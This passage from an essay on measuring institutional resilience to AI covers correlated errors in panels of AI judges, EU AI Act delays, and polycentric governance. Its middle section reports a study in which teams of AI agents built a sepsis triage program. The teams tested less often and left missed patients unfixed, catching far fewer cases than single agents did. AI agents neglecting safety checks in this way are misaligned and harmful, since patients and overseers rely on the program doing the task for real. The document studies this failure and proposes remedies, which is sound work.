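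Kohli instead judged difficulty by how much human readers disagreed, and found that it explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would achieve. Dividing the questions more finely raised this to 14%. The reason for a shared failure may not matter much to an assessor, because a dangerous error that every checker misses does as much damage whether they missed it because it was hard to spot or because they had similar training.

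Effective votes shouldn't be the only measure either. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven AI judges with a separate verification signal. The number of effective votes did not clearly change, but the panel became more accurate because the new vote helped in close decisions. It would be safer to plant known errors, as an agency could with its inspectors, and count how many get past the whole panel.

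### Nine agents and no one responsible for safety

Even checkers with different blind spots are of little use if each leaves the checking to another. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single AI agents with teams made up of a manager and eight programmers that all ran on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose how much weight to give to safety.

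With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of agents wrote it than when a single agent did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points worse on safety than a single agent. The size of the gap on one task was therefore a poor predictor of its size on the other.

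In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Across all five models, a single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than a team's. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for those three behaviours, the difference shrank to 4 points, so the behaviours statistically explain 84% of it. The evidence that responsibility had become diffuse was weaker for the news task. All the models were Anthropic's, and another Anthropic model judged the agents' behaviour.

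Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety goals for the whole system and put one agent in charge of them, with authority to change any part of the program. An assessor of human institutions could similarly check whether anyone is responsible for the combined result. If a country has nine agencies that deal with AI but none has that responsibility, a redundancy score would overrate the country's ability to correct its mistakes.

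### Applying the delay test

The European Union's AI Act supplies some real dates for the delay test.

| Date | What happened or is due to happen |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and legislators later add rules for general-purpose models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties for companies that develop general-purpose models begin |
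| December 2027 | Duties for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, begin under the current timetable |

The duties for high-risk systems will start 80 months after they were proposed, and the Act entered into force halfway through that period. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. An index that counted rule changes might treat the postponement as adaptation. An assessor would need to know whether the delay gave companies and regulators time they needed or mainly spared companies the cost of complying.

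AI could change much faster. Suppose the share of a company's research that AI leads rose from 1% to 25% in six months. The EU's 80 months is about 13 times as long.

This comparison doesn't show that the Act is too late, because a rise in AI's share of research isn't a measure of damage and nobody knows how long people have before some harm from AI becomes irreversible. The EU also learned during those 80 months. Its duties for general-purpose models began 33 months after ChatGPT appeared, which is a fairer measure of its response to a new development than the full 80 months. But a 33-month response can prevent only harms that take longer than that to become irreversible.

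AI might help people detect problems and draft rules sooner, but reaching agreement is often the slowest step. Governments took ten years after setting the Paris goal on adaptation to agree on a list of indicators for it, largely because they disagreed about money and obligations. As in the invented fishery, people could save time by agreeing on the response beforehand. For example, a law could require an outside review once AI leads half of a company's research. Someone other than the company would have to check that figure, because the company would have the most reason to delay the review.

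### Many centres or one

Several researchers want to govern AI through many independent bodies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* divides the resources behind AI into data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy, and examines how communities could run each under Ostrom's principles. Partial examples include data trusts, which manage people's pooled data on their behalf, and the BigScience project, which trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer. The paper also lists obstacles, including the shortage of computing power, free riding, and companies that call a model open while keeping important parts closed. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the same principles inside companies, as rules to keep human employees and AI agents working towards shared goals.

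Accountable monitors and a fair match between what people contribute and what they receive were among the best signs of success in local commons, and both seem useful for AI. Other principles fit less well. Farmers who share a canal can exclude outsiders, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Farmers also suffer if they overuse their own water, while an AI system may harm people who have no connection to the group that runs it.

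The argument for central control is that a single failure may be catastrophic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that if a technology ever lets small groups cause mass destruction, civilization might need much stronger policing and global governance to survive. Suppose each of ten independent laboratories has a 2% chance per year of making an irreversible mistake. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a single authority that is as reliable as each laboratory.

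When mistakes can be reversed, many decision-making centres have an advantage over a single central authority, because they can compare results and copy whichever did best. A central authority's mistake would apply everywhere, and there might be nobody outside it with the power to object. Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to keep handling AI differently, which would at least allow an assessor to compare their approaches.

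Strict common limits therefore make sense for actions that could cause irreversible harm, with room for experiments elsewhere. Some research on polycentric governance supports this mixture, because successful local bodies often depended on a central state willing to enforce rules. The hard part is deciding beforehand which mistakes would be irreversible. For each important decision, an assessor could at least ask who could undo it if the body that made it was wrong.

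### What an assessor could borrow

| Indicator family | What transfers | What must change | What evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National scores for wealth, education and government | Broad differences in how well countries handle familiar disasters | Add who holds influence and what people can still withhold | Whether high-scoring countries reverse harmful policies sooner |
| Community scores and self-ratings | Checking scores against later events, and reporting results by group | Look for useful change after a shock as well as quick recovery | Places that researchers have followed through two similar shocks from AI |
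| Ratings of institutions and learning | Asking whether anyone may challenge the goal | Report the lowest criterion, and whether people can act without AI advice | Whether high-rated institutions correct more mistakes |
| Ostrom's design principles | Accountable monitors, and benefits that match costs | Include outsiders who bear the harm, and allow for models that anyone can copy | A fair sample of AI commons that includes failures |
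| Polycentric governance | Comparing independent experiments | Separate reversible mistakes from irreversible ones | Studies long enough to cover more than one crisis |
| Scale and delays | Adding up the time a response takes | Try several deadlines, because nobody knows the real one | Dated records of AI problems, from first warning to remedy |
| Diversity, redundancy and modularity | Looking for shared causes of failure | Test people and AI systems together, and name who is responsible for the whole | How often real errors get past every check |
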